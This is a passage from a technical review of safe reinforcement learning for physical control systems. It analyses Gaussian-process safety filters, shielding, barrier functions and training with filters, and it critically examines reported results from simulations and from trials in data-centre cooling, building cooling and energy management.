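where $x_{\text{eq}}$ is a state in which the plant can rest, $u_{\text{eq}}$ is the action that holds it there and $K$ is a matrix of feedback gains. The designer also supplies an *invariant set*, a region that the plant never leaves while the backup controller is in charge, whatever the disturbances.

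The switching rule is the one in model predictive shielding, except that a GP replaces the known dynamics. The policy may act only in a *recoverable* state, from which the backup controller could still bring the plant safely into the invariant set within $N$ steps of the policy's action. The test works as follows:

1. Start from a Gaussian centred on the measured state, with the sensor noise as its covariance.
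2. Use the GP to predict the mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ of the state at each of the next $N$ steps, by moment matching.
3. Draw an ellipsoid around each prediction, $(x-\mu_t)^{\top}\Sigma_t^{-1}(x-\mu_t)\le z^2$, where $z$ depends on the tolerated chance of failure per step, $\epsilon_t$.
4. Let the policy act if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe set and the last one lies inside the invariant set. Otherwise, apply the backup controller.

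For instance, if a position must stay between two limits, the predicted position plus or minus $z$ standard deviations must fit between them. Because the backup controller is linear, the program can calculate all of this from formulas instead of simulating thousands of random trajectories.

The proof works by induction. The plant starts in the invariant set, where the backup controller is safe. Whenever the policy acts, the test has just confirmed that the backup controller can still recover, and whenever the test fails, the backup controller carries out the recovery confirmed earlier. By the union bound, the probability of failure over a run is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. Unlike a barrier filter with a wide band, the shield always has an action to fall back on.

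The theorem assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, that the GP is calibrated and that the predicted distributions are close to Gaussian. Goodall and Belardinelli checked the last assumption with statistical tests on 5,000 sampled trajectories per task. Most steps of the cart-pole predictions passed. In the obstacle-avoidance tasks, steps 12 to 20 all failed the test for skewness. With that many samples, a test can detect harmless departures from a Gaussian, but a tolerance of one in 10,000 depends on the extreme tails of the distribution, where small departures matter most.

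The ellipsoids are also smaller than the theorem requires. The default $z=3.82$ comes from the one-dimensional Gaussian distribution, where it covers 99.99% of the probability. In the cart-pole's four-dimensional state space, an ellipsoid of that size contains only about 99.4%, and containing 99.99% would take $z\approx4.85$. The tolerance should also cover the entire recovery, but the calculation treats each predicted step separately.

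### From early violations to none

With an empty GP, the shield either rejects almost every action or accepts almost every one, depending on the signal variance. Safe PILCO's check has the same weakness. When the shield rejects an action, the system remains safe because the backup controller stays in charge. Goodall and Belardinelli report temporary violations before the GP was calibrated, but they show these only as learning curves and do not give a count or the step at which the violations stopped. The algorithm also fills its data buffer with random experience before the main loop, and the published pseudocode does not apply the shield to those actions.

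By the end of training, the shielded controller had a safety probability of 1.000 in all ten simulated tasks, averaged over five runs. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) reached 1.000 in two of the tasks, and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier in one. On the second obstacle task, CPO's safety probability was 0.939 and PPO's was 0. Two earlier shielding methods also scored 1.000 in every task, but they used the exact dynamics and ran without noise or disturbances.

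The shield reduced performance somewhat. On a cart-pole task that rewarded moving the cart to one side, its return was 30.7, compared with 43.2 and 65.1 for the two shields with exact dynamics and 152 for CPO, which had a safety probability of 0.98.

Six of the ten tasks are easy for this method because they involve a point moving along a line or in a plane with linear dynamics, and the backup controller only has to brake. In the other four, the backup controller's gains came from linearising the simulator's dynamics, so the controller started with knowledge of the plant that the GP lacked.

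The theoretical safety levels don't match the tolerance of 0.00001 per step given in the results caption. That tolerance would guarantee a safety probability of 0.998 over 200 steps and 0.99 over 1,000 steps. The printed values are 0.98 and 0.90, which correspond to a tolerance of 0.0001, the default in the appendix. The two road tasks, with up to 200 steps, have a printed value of 0.99, which matches neither tolerance. The paper's estimate that a sampling method would need 46,000 samples per check is also consistent with a tolerance of 0.0001. At 0.00001, the method would need about 460,000.

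In the tenth task, a one-legged hopping robot called Hopper with 11 state components had a perfect safety score, but the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted. The robot collected exactly 1,000 points, one for each step it stayed upright. The invariant set was so small that the shield treated nearly every state as unrecoverable, and more GP data would not have enlarged it. Goodall and Belardinelli had estimated this set with 256 simulated trajectories per candidate size. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence, far above the tolerance of 0.01%.

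More data also make each check slower. An exact GP's computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so the default buffer holds only 1,000. With that many, choosing one cart-pole action with a 20-step recovery took 1.65 seconds, long enough for a real cart-pole to fall over. A sparse GP, which summarised 5,000 measurements with 500 representative points, took 2.38 seconds.

### A certified probability that should rise with data

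Instead of a fixed tolerance, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a safety probability from the data. Their method, KBSE, learns a function $B$ that is low at the starting state $s_0$ and at least $\nu$ at every unsafe state, so its sign is the reverse of the barrier functions above. If the expected value of $B$ rises by at most $c$ per step, then

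$$P(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps})\ \le\ \frac{B(s_0)+cT}{\nu}.$$

With $B(s_0)=0.05$, $\nu=1$, $T=200$ and $c=0.001$, the plant stays safe with probability at least 0.75. Data enter through $c$. KBSE estimates the expected next value of $B$ with a kernel method closely related to GP regression, and adds an allowance for error of $r_N$ times the RKHS norm of $B$. For $N$ samples and a confidence of $1-\zeta$,

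$$r_N=\frac{1+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\zeta)}}{\sqrt N}.$$

Quadrupling the number of samples halves the allowance $r_N$. With $\zeta=10^{-5}$, $r_N$ is 0.26 for 500 samples and 0.13 for 2,000, the two sample sizes in the experiments. The appendix uses $1+\sqrt{10}$ as the numerator of $r_N$, apparently because it takes a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one. This makes the allowance 28% too small and lowers the confidence from 99.999% to 99.3%.

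Majumdar and colleagues tested KBSE on seven simulated plants. They report the certified probability only at the end of training, so we can't see how it rose with data, but they do report when violations occurred. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, compares the violation rates before and after the point by which 90% of the violations had occurred.

| Plant | Violations | Point in training by which 90% had occurred | Final certified probability | Later violation rate compared with earlier |
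|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4,211 | 82% | 0.643 | 2 times lower |
| Mountain car | 342 | 82% | 0.572 | 2 times lower |
| Inverted pendulum | 24 | 7% | 0.972 | 119 times lower |
| Hopper | 5,250 | 69% | 0.958 | 4 times lower |
| Walker | 7,289 | 27% | 0.915 | 24 times lower |
| Ant | 105,113 | 53% | 0.729 | 8 times lower |
| Humanoid | 923 | 21% | 0.872 | 35 times lower |

If violations were spread evenly, 90% of them would occur in the first 90% of training, so the first two plants improved little. One reason for the high violation counts is that KBSE's pseudocode corrects an action only when the plant is already in an unsafe state, so it helps the plant return to safety but does not prevent it from first becoming unsafe.

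The certified probabilities are hard to reconcile with the theorem. The norm of $B$ is at least $\nu$, so the allowance for error is at least $r_N\nu$ per step. At the state where $B$ is lowest, the expected next value of $B$ cannot be lower. If the estimate satisfies this, $c$ is at least $r_N\nu$ and the bound on the failure probability is at least $r_NT$. For the pendulum, with 500 samples and 200 steps, $r_NT$ is 52, so the bound guarantees nothing. Certifying any positive safety probability would take more than 1.3 million samples. The discrepancy may arise because the printed formula for $c$ takes the minimum over states, although the condition must hold at every state. Until someone resolves it, the certified values are better treated as scores than as guarantees.

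### Violations, band width and interventions

Progress can be judged by the width of the band, the number of interventions or the number of violations, and each can improve while another gets worse. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the policy always proposes $a=0.3$ at $x=0.8$.

| Prior $\sigma_f$ | Measurements | Half-width of the band | Size of the filter's correction | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
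| 0.4 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 |

The second and third rows have equally wide bands, but only one is safe. The band's width measures only how certain the GP is. An engineer has to compare predictions with later measurements to find out whether that certainty is justified.

As data accumulate, the filter's corrections shrink for the cautious GP, because the filter no longer needs such a large margin, and grow for the overconfident GP, because the filter at first underestimates how strongly the plant drifts outwards. The intervention rate can also fall because the policy has learned to stay away from the boundary, even if the filter has not changed. The time until a barrier filter becomes feasible, about six seconds for the car simulated by Capone and colleagues, does not establish safety,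 because a band that is narrow but wrong makes a filter feasible immediately.

The number of violations is the most direct measure of safety, but it depends on how often the plant approaches the boundary and where the designer has set it. Majumdar and colleagues repeated the Hopper training with three minimum heights for the robot's centre of mass. There were 3,745 violations with a limit of 0.8 metres, 2,155 with 0.75 metres and none with 0.7 metres.

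## Does the learned policy become safe, or only the filtered system?

A filter can prevent every violation during training and still leave the policy as unsafe as it was at the start. In the one-dimensional example with a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the filter at $x=0.8$ permits actions up to $-0.1$. Whether the policy proposes 0, 0.3 or 0.5, the filter changes the action to $-0.1$, the state moves to 0.9 and the reward is the same. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect *action aliasing*. Without the filter, the same proposals would move the state to 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5.

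The policy could still discover a better proposal by chance, but this may take a long time. If it draws its proposals from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, only about one in 30,000 falls below $-0.1$, where different proposals begin to have different results.

### What the learner records

Suppose the policy proposes an action of 0.3 and the plant receives $-0.1$. The effect on the policy depends on which of the two actions the learner stores and whether it subtracts a penalty for the correction. Here the penalty is $\alpha$ times the squared correction.

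| Information used | Record of the step | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.3 led to 0.9 | No reason to prefer $-0.1$ to 0.3 |
| Executed action | $-0.1$ led to 0.9 | Correct information about $-0.1$, none about 0.3 |
| Proposed action and penalty | 0.3 led to 0.9, with $0.16\alpha$ less reward | Proposals move towards $-0.1$ |

Algorithms such as PPO need the proposed action, because their updates assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions. SAC and DDPG can learn from actions chosen in other ways, so they can use either the proposed or the executed action. But they also train a *critic*, a network that estimates the long-term value of each action, and they adjust the policy towards actions with high estimates. If the data contain only executed actions, the critic's estimate for the action 0.3 is an extrapolation and may be far too high.

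Another approach makes the filter the last layer of the policy and differentiates through it. This does not remove the problem. When the filter corrects an action to meet a single condition $w^{\top}a\ge b$, the derivative of the executed action with respect to the proposed one is

$$I-\frac{ww^{\top}}{\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

This matrix removes any change in the direction of $w$, the direction that matters for safety. With a single motor, the matrix is zero, so the policy receives no gradient. Markgraf and colleagues found in experiments that aliasing did more harm here than when they treated the filter as part of the plant. With suitable penalties, the approach matched or outperformed the alternative in a range of tasks.

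### RL-CBF's guiding term

Cheng and colleagues add the filter's past corrections to the policy. If $a_k^{\text{RL}}$ is the output of the policy network after $k$ updates and $u_j$ is the correction that the filter made to the $j$-th policy, the plant receives

$$a_k=a_k^{\text{RL}}+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}u_j+u_k.$$

In the example, the initial policy proposes 0.3 and the filter corrects it by $-0.4$. Suppose the network's output rises to 0.35 after an update. RL-CBF adds the stored $-0.4$, so the filter receives a proposal of $-0.05$ and corrects it by $-0.05$. Without the stored term, the correction would be $-0.45$. The learner therefore searches around actions the plant has already carried out rather than around the network's unsafe proposals.

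Calculating the sum exactly would require keeping every earlier policy network and solving a quadratic program for each, so a second neural network approximates it. In the representative pendulum trials, the filter was inactive by the last iteration. However, the safe controller added the outputs of both networks, and the policy network alone may still have been unsafe.

The pendulum is a favourable case because its reward is highest when it is upright, in the middle of the safe region. A policy that performs well therefore tends to stay away from the boundary, and a trial that stays near upright is little evidence of what the policy would do elsewhere.

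The stored corrections can also remain overly conservative after the GP has more data. With a prior standard deviation of 0.4 and no data, the filter would change an action of 0.3 to $-0.5$, and RL-CBF would store a correction of $-0.8$. After 100 measurements, the filter would allow any action up to $-0.12$. It would therefore leave $-0.5$ unchanged, and the policy network would have to learn from the reward to offset the excess correction.

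### Penalising corrections

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, study three changes to training:

- The filter corrects actions during training, not just afterwards.
- The reward at each step falls by $\alpha\lVert a^{\text{RL}}-a\rVert^2$, where $a$ is the executed action.
- Each episode starts from a state where the filter can find a safe plan.

They trained PPO to fly a simulated Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, along a figure of eight. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so following it exactly meant violating them. The predictive filter planned 20 steps ahead. The table shows the average return over five training runs, out of a maximum of 250. In the first two rows, PPO trained without any of the three changes, and $\beta$ is a fixed penalty for each step in violation.

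| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, $\beta=0$ | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Unfiltered, $\beta=0.1$ | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| All changes, $\alpha=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| All changes, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| All changes, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
| All changes, $\alpha=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

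The policy with the highest return under the filter was almost useless without it. At $\alpha=10$, the average return was the same with or without the filter, but removing the filter raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50. Every policy, including this one, violated the limits without the filter, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. With the filter, no policy violated them in the final tests. The few violations during training occurred because the filter used softened constraints.

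Training with all three changes and $\alpha=1$ took 2.5 times fewer steps to pass a return of 200 than training with none of them and no penalty. Each step took about five times as long to compute, but slower computation matters less on a real robot, where the time and risk of each trial are the main concern.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie with the filter on. Training with all three changes and $\alpha=1$ raised the average return from 263.5 to 316.1, out of a maximum of 375. But unfiltered training with a penalty of 1 per violation reached 311.7, so most of the improvement did not require a filter during training.

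These flights were not cold starts, because the policies had trained in simulation and the filter's model of the real drone came from earlier unfiltered flights. The filter allowed for a model error of up to 0.0515, the mean plus three standard deviations, but the largest error Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had measured was 0.1267.

### Training for a filter-free policy

*CBF-RL* aims to make the filter unnecessary after training. It combines a barrier filter with the additional reward

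$$r_{\text{cbf}}=\min\{w^{\top}a^{\text{RL}}-b,\ 0\}+\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert a^{\text{RL}}-a\rVert^2}{c^2}\Big)-1,$$

where $c$ is a scale that the designer chooses. The first term penalises a proposal by how far it misses the barrier condition. The rest penalises the distance between the proposal and the executed action, but never by more than 1, so that a large correction does not overwhelm the task reward.

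In the test, a simulated robot had to cross a plane with obstacles. The table shows how often it reached the goal in 1,000 random layouts with each training variant.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When its filter was removed, the filter-only policy did worse than a policy trained without one. A likely reason is that the unfiltered policy sometimes hit obstacles during training and lost reward, while the filter prevented collisions that the filter-only policy could have learned from.

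Even the policy trained with both components failed about seven times as often without the filter. It outperformed the reward-only policy by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in 1,000 tests. When training included random disturbances to the robot's motion, the gap grew to 4.1 points, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance. The filter's clearer benefits were faster learning and protection from collisions during training.

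The same approach worked on a real humanoid robot, a Unitree G1, after training in simulation. Without a filter, the robot avoided obstacles even when its velocity command directed it towards them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, on which a policy trained without the barrier components stumbled. These demonstrations do not establish a failure rate.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) report in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that multi-robot policies trained using SAC with a safety filter collided in 98% of episodes after they removed the filter. They attribute this to a critic that overrates unsafe proposals and to a lack of training data from near-collisions. Their method uses implicit Q-learning, which learns only from executed actions and never uses the critic's estimates for actions missing from the data. To make up for the missing near-collision data,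 they generate artificial states close to obstacles, compute the filter's action in each state and train the policy to imitate it.

Small imitation errors have a limited effect, much as bounded slack does in RL-CBF. If a policy controls the robots' velocities directly and violates the continuous barrier condition by at most $\bar\nu$, it keeps $h\ge-\bar\nu/\alpha$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 per second and the policy approaches an obstacle at most 0.05 metres per second too fast, it can enter the safety margin by at most 5 centimetres, so a margin wider than that prevents a collision.

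With the new method, policies that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes. In the hardest of these settings, three robots controlled by acceleration among four obstacles, an implementation of *CBF-RL* collided in 44% of episodes. *CBF-RL* was not designed for teams, and neither method had any collisions with a single robot under velocity control. Policies that could observe the whole scene did worse, colliding in up to 8.3% of episodes even with the new method.

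Gadipudi and colleagues used a filter with known dynamics. A GP filter at a cold start would be poorly suited to training a policy, because if its prior is overconfident, the policy learns to imitate unsafe actions. Once the filter is removed, later measurements cannot correct the policy without retraining.

Other recent designs keep the filter permanently. *FAITH* (2026) adds no safety term to the reward and lets the policy adapt to corrections through their effect on performance. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), each policy runs with the filter it trained with and learns strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. The policy in these designs need not be safe by itself, but the filter must let the combined system perform well.

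### When filtering costs no performance

Oh and colleagues prove that this is possible if the filter is as permissive as safety allows. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can keep the plant safe forever, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contain every action that is certain to keep the next state in $\Omega^*$. A *perfect filter* $\phi$ meets two conditions:

- Its output $\phi(s,a)$ is always in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$.
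- It leaves every action in $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ unchanged.

The theorem assumes that every episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that rewards are bounded, and that the plant, reward and filter do not change over time. Training is then safe whatever actions the policy proposes. An RL algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter, provided its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold. If a policy's filtered return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the return of the best policy that never violates safety.

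The last claim follows from comparing two optimisation problems. For any estimate $V$ of the long-term value of a state,

$$\sup_{a}\big\{r(s,\phi(s,a))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\}=\sup_{a\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\big\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\sup$ means the highest value attainable or approachable. The left side covers all proposals after filtering and the right side covers only safe actions. They are equal because a perfect filter can produce every safe action and no others. Repeating this calculation leads to a unique optimal value function, which must therefore be the same for both problems.

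The theorem applies to the policy and filter together. If the best safe action is $-0.1$ and the filter maps 0.5 to $-0.1$, a policy that proposes 0.5 is also optimal. Learning an optimal policy therefore doesn't guarantee that it is safe without the filter, and Oh and colleagues recommend running it with the same filter after training. The theorem also doesn't specify how long learning takes.

### Why an uncertain GP filter does not qualify

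A GP filter at a cold start can fail both conditions for a perfect filter. Suppose $d=0.2$ everywhere in the one-dimensional example. At $x=0.8$, a perfect filter would permit any action up to 0. With a prior standard deviation of 0.01, the GP filter permits an action of 0.08, which is unsafe. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, it permits only actions up to $-0.3$ and so rejects many safe ones.

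Excessive caution can lower the best achievable return. If the reward is highest at the boundary, a perfect filter lets the plant reach $x=1$. Under the GP filter with a standard deviation of 0.2 and no data, the margin follows

$$h_{t+1}\ge0.5\,h_t+0.2,$$

so a policy that always pushes outwards ends up at $x=0.6$. No amount of policy training can bring it closer until the GP has more data. Even with exact knowledge of $d$, a barrier filter with $\eta=0.5$ would permit only $-0.1$ at $x=0.8$, so data alone would not make it perfect.

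The theorem also requires safety with certainty, but a GP's confidence band holds only with a stated probability. If the plant's noise is Gaussian, it is unbounded and could push the plant out of a bounded safe set after any action, so $\Omega^*$ would be empty.

A GP filter also changes as it learns. With a prior standard deviation of 0.4, a proposal of 0.3 leads to 0.72 after one measurement and to 0.88 after 100. Records of proposed actions therefore become outdated, while records of executed actions remain correct because the plant has not changed. This is an advantage of learning from executed actions during a cold start, provided the learner does not overrate actions it has never tried.

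Correction penalties can also be misleading at this stage. After one measurement, the same GP filter changes a safe proposal of $-0.2$ to $-0.28$, and the learner is penalized for the correction. The overconfident filter accepts the unsafe action 0.08 without a penalty. Until the GP is accurate, the penalty trains the policy to agree with the GP even where the GP is wrong about safety.

### Learned filters in Safety Gymnasium

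Oh and colleagues tested approximate filters on the same two simulated car tasks in which they compared CPO with SAC. The tasks, reaching a goal and driving quickly around a circle, come from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of standard safe-RL tasks. They first used RL to train a fallback policy and a value function that estimates whether a state is safe. From these they built two filters:

- The value-based filter accepts the policy's action if the learned value is above a threshold, and otherwise applies the fallback.
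- The rollout-based filter works like model predictive shielding, with the fallback as its backup controller. It looks up to 100 steps ahead and accepts the action if the car safely comes to a near stop.

The rollout-based filter had no violations while the task policy trained. The value-based filter had some, because its neural network made errors, but fewer than CPO or unfiltered SAC. Both filtered learners matched or exceeded the final returns of these baselines. On the circle task, the learner with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and reached the highest return, probably because without the filter, driving fast near the wall leads to many collisions that end the episode.

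The results support the claim that filtering need not reduce performance, but neither filter had a cold start. The fallback policy had trained for 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the task policies, and the violation counts exclude any violations during that earlier training. The rollout-based filter also relied on the simulator to predict what the car would do. For the value-based filter, the team tried several thresholds and kept the one that best combined high return with few violations. Doing this on a real car would have meant accepting the violations at the rejected thresholds.

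## What have trials in industrial and energy systems shown?

Learning controllers have run cooling plants and home batteries, but engineers rarely start them cold. A limited search for trials in buildings, power systems and process control found no trial on a real plant that began with both an arbitrary policy and an untrained GP. The closest real case began with random actions and an empty model, but the model was linear, and the protection came from narrow limits on the actions. The closest case with a GP is a simulation that began with a working controller and 200 measurements.

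### Random exploration in a working data centre

Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, describe a trial on the server floor of a large Google data centre. Dozens of air handlers, each with a fan and a water valve, had to keep the air reaching the servers near a target temperature and maintain a small pressure difference between aisles. The controller's initial linear model predicted no change in the state whatever the fans and valves did. For three hours the controller moved each control at random:

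$$a_{t+1}=\min\{a_{\max},\ \max\{a_{\min},\ a_t+v_t\}\},\qquad v_t\sim\text{Uniform}(-\Delta,\Delta).$$

The team took the range from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$ from historical data. Where there are no such data, they suggest starting with a conservative range and widening it gradually. The step limit $\Delta$ protects the hardware from abrupt changes, but it restricts exploration only briefly. At one step every 30 seconds, a control's standard deviation would reach about $11\Delta$ after three hours (360 steps) without the range limits.

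The size of the plant probably helped too. In the model, the air temperature at each location depends on at most six nearby air handlers. The average of six independent random changes has a standard deviation about 40% of that of a single change.

After the exploration, the controller used the learned model to plan its actions. Lazic and colleagues compared this model with two others, using each to control the floor for about a day. The costs in the table cover only the times and places where temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

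| Data used to fit the model | Average cost | Share of data close to both targets |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random exploration | 110.2 | 85.8% |
| A week under the existing controllers | 117.9 | 77.2% |
| Three hours under a controller that treated its latest model as correct | 140.4 | 87.9% |

The week of historical data was 56 times as long as the exploration but less informative, because the existing controllers had held the plant nearly steady. Conditions differed between the test days, but the costs ranked in the same order in all four combinations of water temperature and server load.

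Lazic and colleagues describe the exploration as safe but do not report how often temperatures or pressures left their limits during those three hours. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports a 17.9% cost reduction from the trial, but that figure matches the fall in the controller's own cost function, from 142.2 to 116.7. The monetary saving was 6% when the new controller used the same type of temperature target as the existing controllers, and about 9% when it directly regulated the temperature of the air reaching the servers.

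### Starting from an existing controller's data

Later trials in commercial buildings began with a trained model. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials at two cooling plants, one on a university campus and one in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller, BCOOLER, first learned from less than a year of records from each plant's rule-based controller. It used an ensemble of ten neural networks to predict energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits, such as water temperatures.

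Every five minutes BCOOLER generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 constraints on its actions. It then discarded any combination for which

$$\mu+\sigma>c,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the ensemble's mean and standard deviation for a constrained quantity and $c$ is its upper limit. This is like a GP filter with $\beta=1$. If the prediction errors were Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, an action that only just passed would still exceed the limit 16% of the time. The team accepted occasional small violations of these limits, but not of the action constraints. BCOOLER chose an exploratory action 5% of the time, or about 14 times in a full day, and only from the combinations that had passed.

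The historical data caused the same problem as in the data centre. The rule-based controller had kept many settings unchanged, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's load rather than from the actions. Luo and colleagues removed misleading inputs and tested the model against relationships that engineers knew, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses when demand is low. They eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's operation, although they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller.

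A GP would not have extracted the missing information either, but its uncertainty band would have stayed wide at untried settings if the length scale was right.

Sometimes no combination passed every test, and in some cases the cause was conflicting constraints rather than weak actuators or a lack of data. The rule-based system then took over while the team and Trane Technologies, which supplied the building-management system, worked out which constraints to relax. The rule-based system also took over automatically if BCOOLER violated a limit by more than a set tolerance. Either team could switch BCOOLER off, and it could take control only after an operator had enabled it.

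BCOOLER alternated daily with the old controller for three months and used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. Luo and colleagues show constraint results for one trial, in which BCOOLER met the limits about as often as the old controller. They had set some limits so tightly that both controllers violated them. These results are averages over the whole trial, so they could mask an unusually bad first week. The energy comparison also excludes the first two hours after each change of controller.

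*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two live field experiments, not a broad rollout. More recently, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites Zhan and colleagues (2025) for savings of 14–21% from RL trained on recorded data in a production data centre. *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* reports cooling savings of about 15–25% from a simulation and a pilot deployment. Energy savings don't show that a controller was safe in its first hours, since it could overheat a room on its first day and still save energy over three months.

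### Handing control to a fallback rule

The clearest figures for an untrained policy come from a simulation. Ceusters, Ramirez Camargo and colleagues (2022), in *Safe reinforcement learning for multi-energy management systems with known constraint functions*, modelled a site with a boiler, a heat pump, a combined heat and power unit, wind and solar generation, and storage for heat and electricity. Heat production had to match demand to within 15%. They compared three ways of dealing with a proposed action that failed this test:

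- SafeFallback hands control to a fixed rule, which runs the combined heat and power unit first and uses the boiler for the rest.
- GiveSafe asks the policy for new actions until one passes.
- OptLayer applies the nearest action that passes.

The table shows averages over five runs. Each controller's score is the loss of the trained, unfiltered learner divided by that controller's loss. The loss combines energy costs and the mismatch between heat production and demand.

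| Method | Score before training | Heat deviation before training | Score after training | Heat deviation after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 35.5% | 146.0% | 100.0% | 21.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 15.6% | 104.0% | 10.4% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 15.0% | 98.2% | 10.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 7.0% | 102.9% | 10.1% |

SafeFallback's high initial score came mostly from its fixed rule, because most of the untrained policy's actions failed the test. The unfiltered learner needed about 85,000 steps, or nearly two and a half simulated years, to match that score. Training raised SafeFallback's heat deviation from 7.0% to 10.1%, because the learner could save money by using some of the permitted tolerance.

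The policy was arbitrary, but the safety test used models of the equipment that Ceusters and colleagues had fitted to historical data, which they assumed would be available. When they replaced the models of the heat pump and heat store with simpler equations, the initial deviation under SafeFallback rose to 7.6%. They call the safety guarantee a hard one, but it depends on the accuracy of the models. They suggest using a GP for plants with only limited safe data, but leave this to future work.

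In other energy simulations, most of the necessary knowledge was also built into the filter. The safety guarantee in *Optimal Management of Grid-Interactive Efficient Buildings via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) depends on hard rules that the designer knows in advance. In *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022), a power-dispatch agent had to keep enough energy in its batteries for the local network to run disconnected from the main grid. It always met this requirement with a safety layer, but the trained agent violated it when the researchers removed the layer.

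*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) later tested this approach on four copies of a house's electrical installation, each with a real battery, solar panels and grid connection. Electric heaters reproduced recorded household consumption and the charging of a car. An RL agent for each installation first learned to imitate a simple charging rule from three months of data, then continued to learn during the trial.

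The imitation explained only about half of the variation in the rule's actions. A safety layer therefore checked the agents' actions every five seconds against the equipment's power limits and a grid limit of 9.2 kilowatts. It applied the nearest acceptable action, or a fallback rule if the agent's proposed action was too far from any acceptable one.

The trial lasted 48 days, and four types of controller rotated between the houses daily, so each RL agent controlled its house for about 12 days and made roughly 1,150 decisions. RL cost 25.5% more than the other methods and exceeded the grid limit by a total of 593.9 watt-hours, equivalent to exceeding it by one kilowatt for 36 minutes. A decision-tree controller with the same safety layer exceeded it by 27.1 watt-hours. Ruddick and colleagues conclude that the layer allows safe online training if the constraint formulas are accurate, but that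 it remains prone to error.

### A known linear model and a GP for the rest

Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, come closer to the GP designs in the earlier sections. Their plant is

$$\dot x=Ax+Bu+g(x),$$

where $A$ and $B$ form a known linear model and a GP learns $g$. The initial policy is a linear controller that stabilises the known part. A filter picks the action closest to that controller's proposal that satisfies

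$$\nabla V^{\top}(Ax+Bu+\mu)+\beta\sigma\lVert\nabla V\rVert+\lambda V\ \le\ s.$$

$V$ is a Lyapunov function, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it must fall, and $s\ge0$ is a slack variable. The safety theorem applies only when no slack is needed, and Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that it does not account for risk accumulated over many steps.

One study tested the method on a simulation of three connected water tanks, whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. The Gaussian-process model started with 200 measurements, taken one per second near steady operation. With the filter on, the levels stayed within the limits for about 2,000 seconds of exploration. Without it, one level dropped to 44.8%, but its target was 45.2%, already close to the lower limit, so this was a mild test of the filter.

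The GP was often overconfident. In a smaller simulation with two state components, its 95% band contained only 37% of test points during the first three rounds of exploration, yet no violations occurred. The filter used a somewhat wider band, but about half of the points would still have been outside it if the errors were roughly Gaussian. The lack of violations is therefore better evidence for the linear controller and the cautious limits than for the GP's band. The 95% band contained all test points in the fourth round, when the GP had 1,000 measurements.

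The choice of kernel also made a large difference for the tanks. For the second tank, the 95% band contained 54.3% of test points with a squared-exponential kernel and 99.9% with a Matérn kernel. According to the paper, an exact GP took 66.5 seconds per query, but the controller had to act every second. A sparse GP took about 0.03 seconds, but its band contained at most 83.5% of the second tank's test points.

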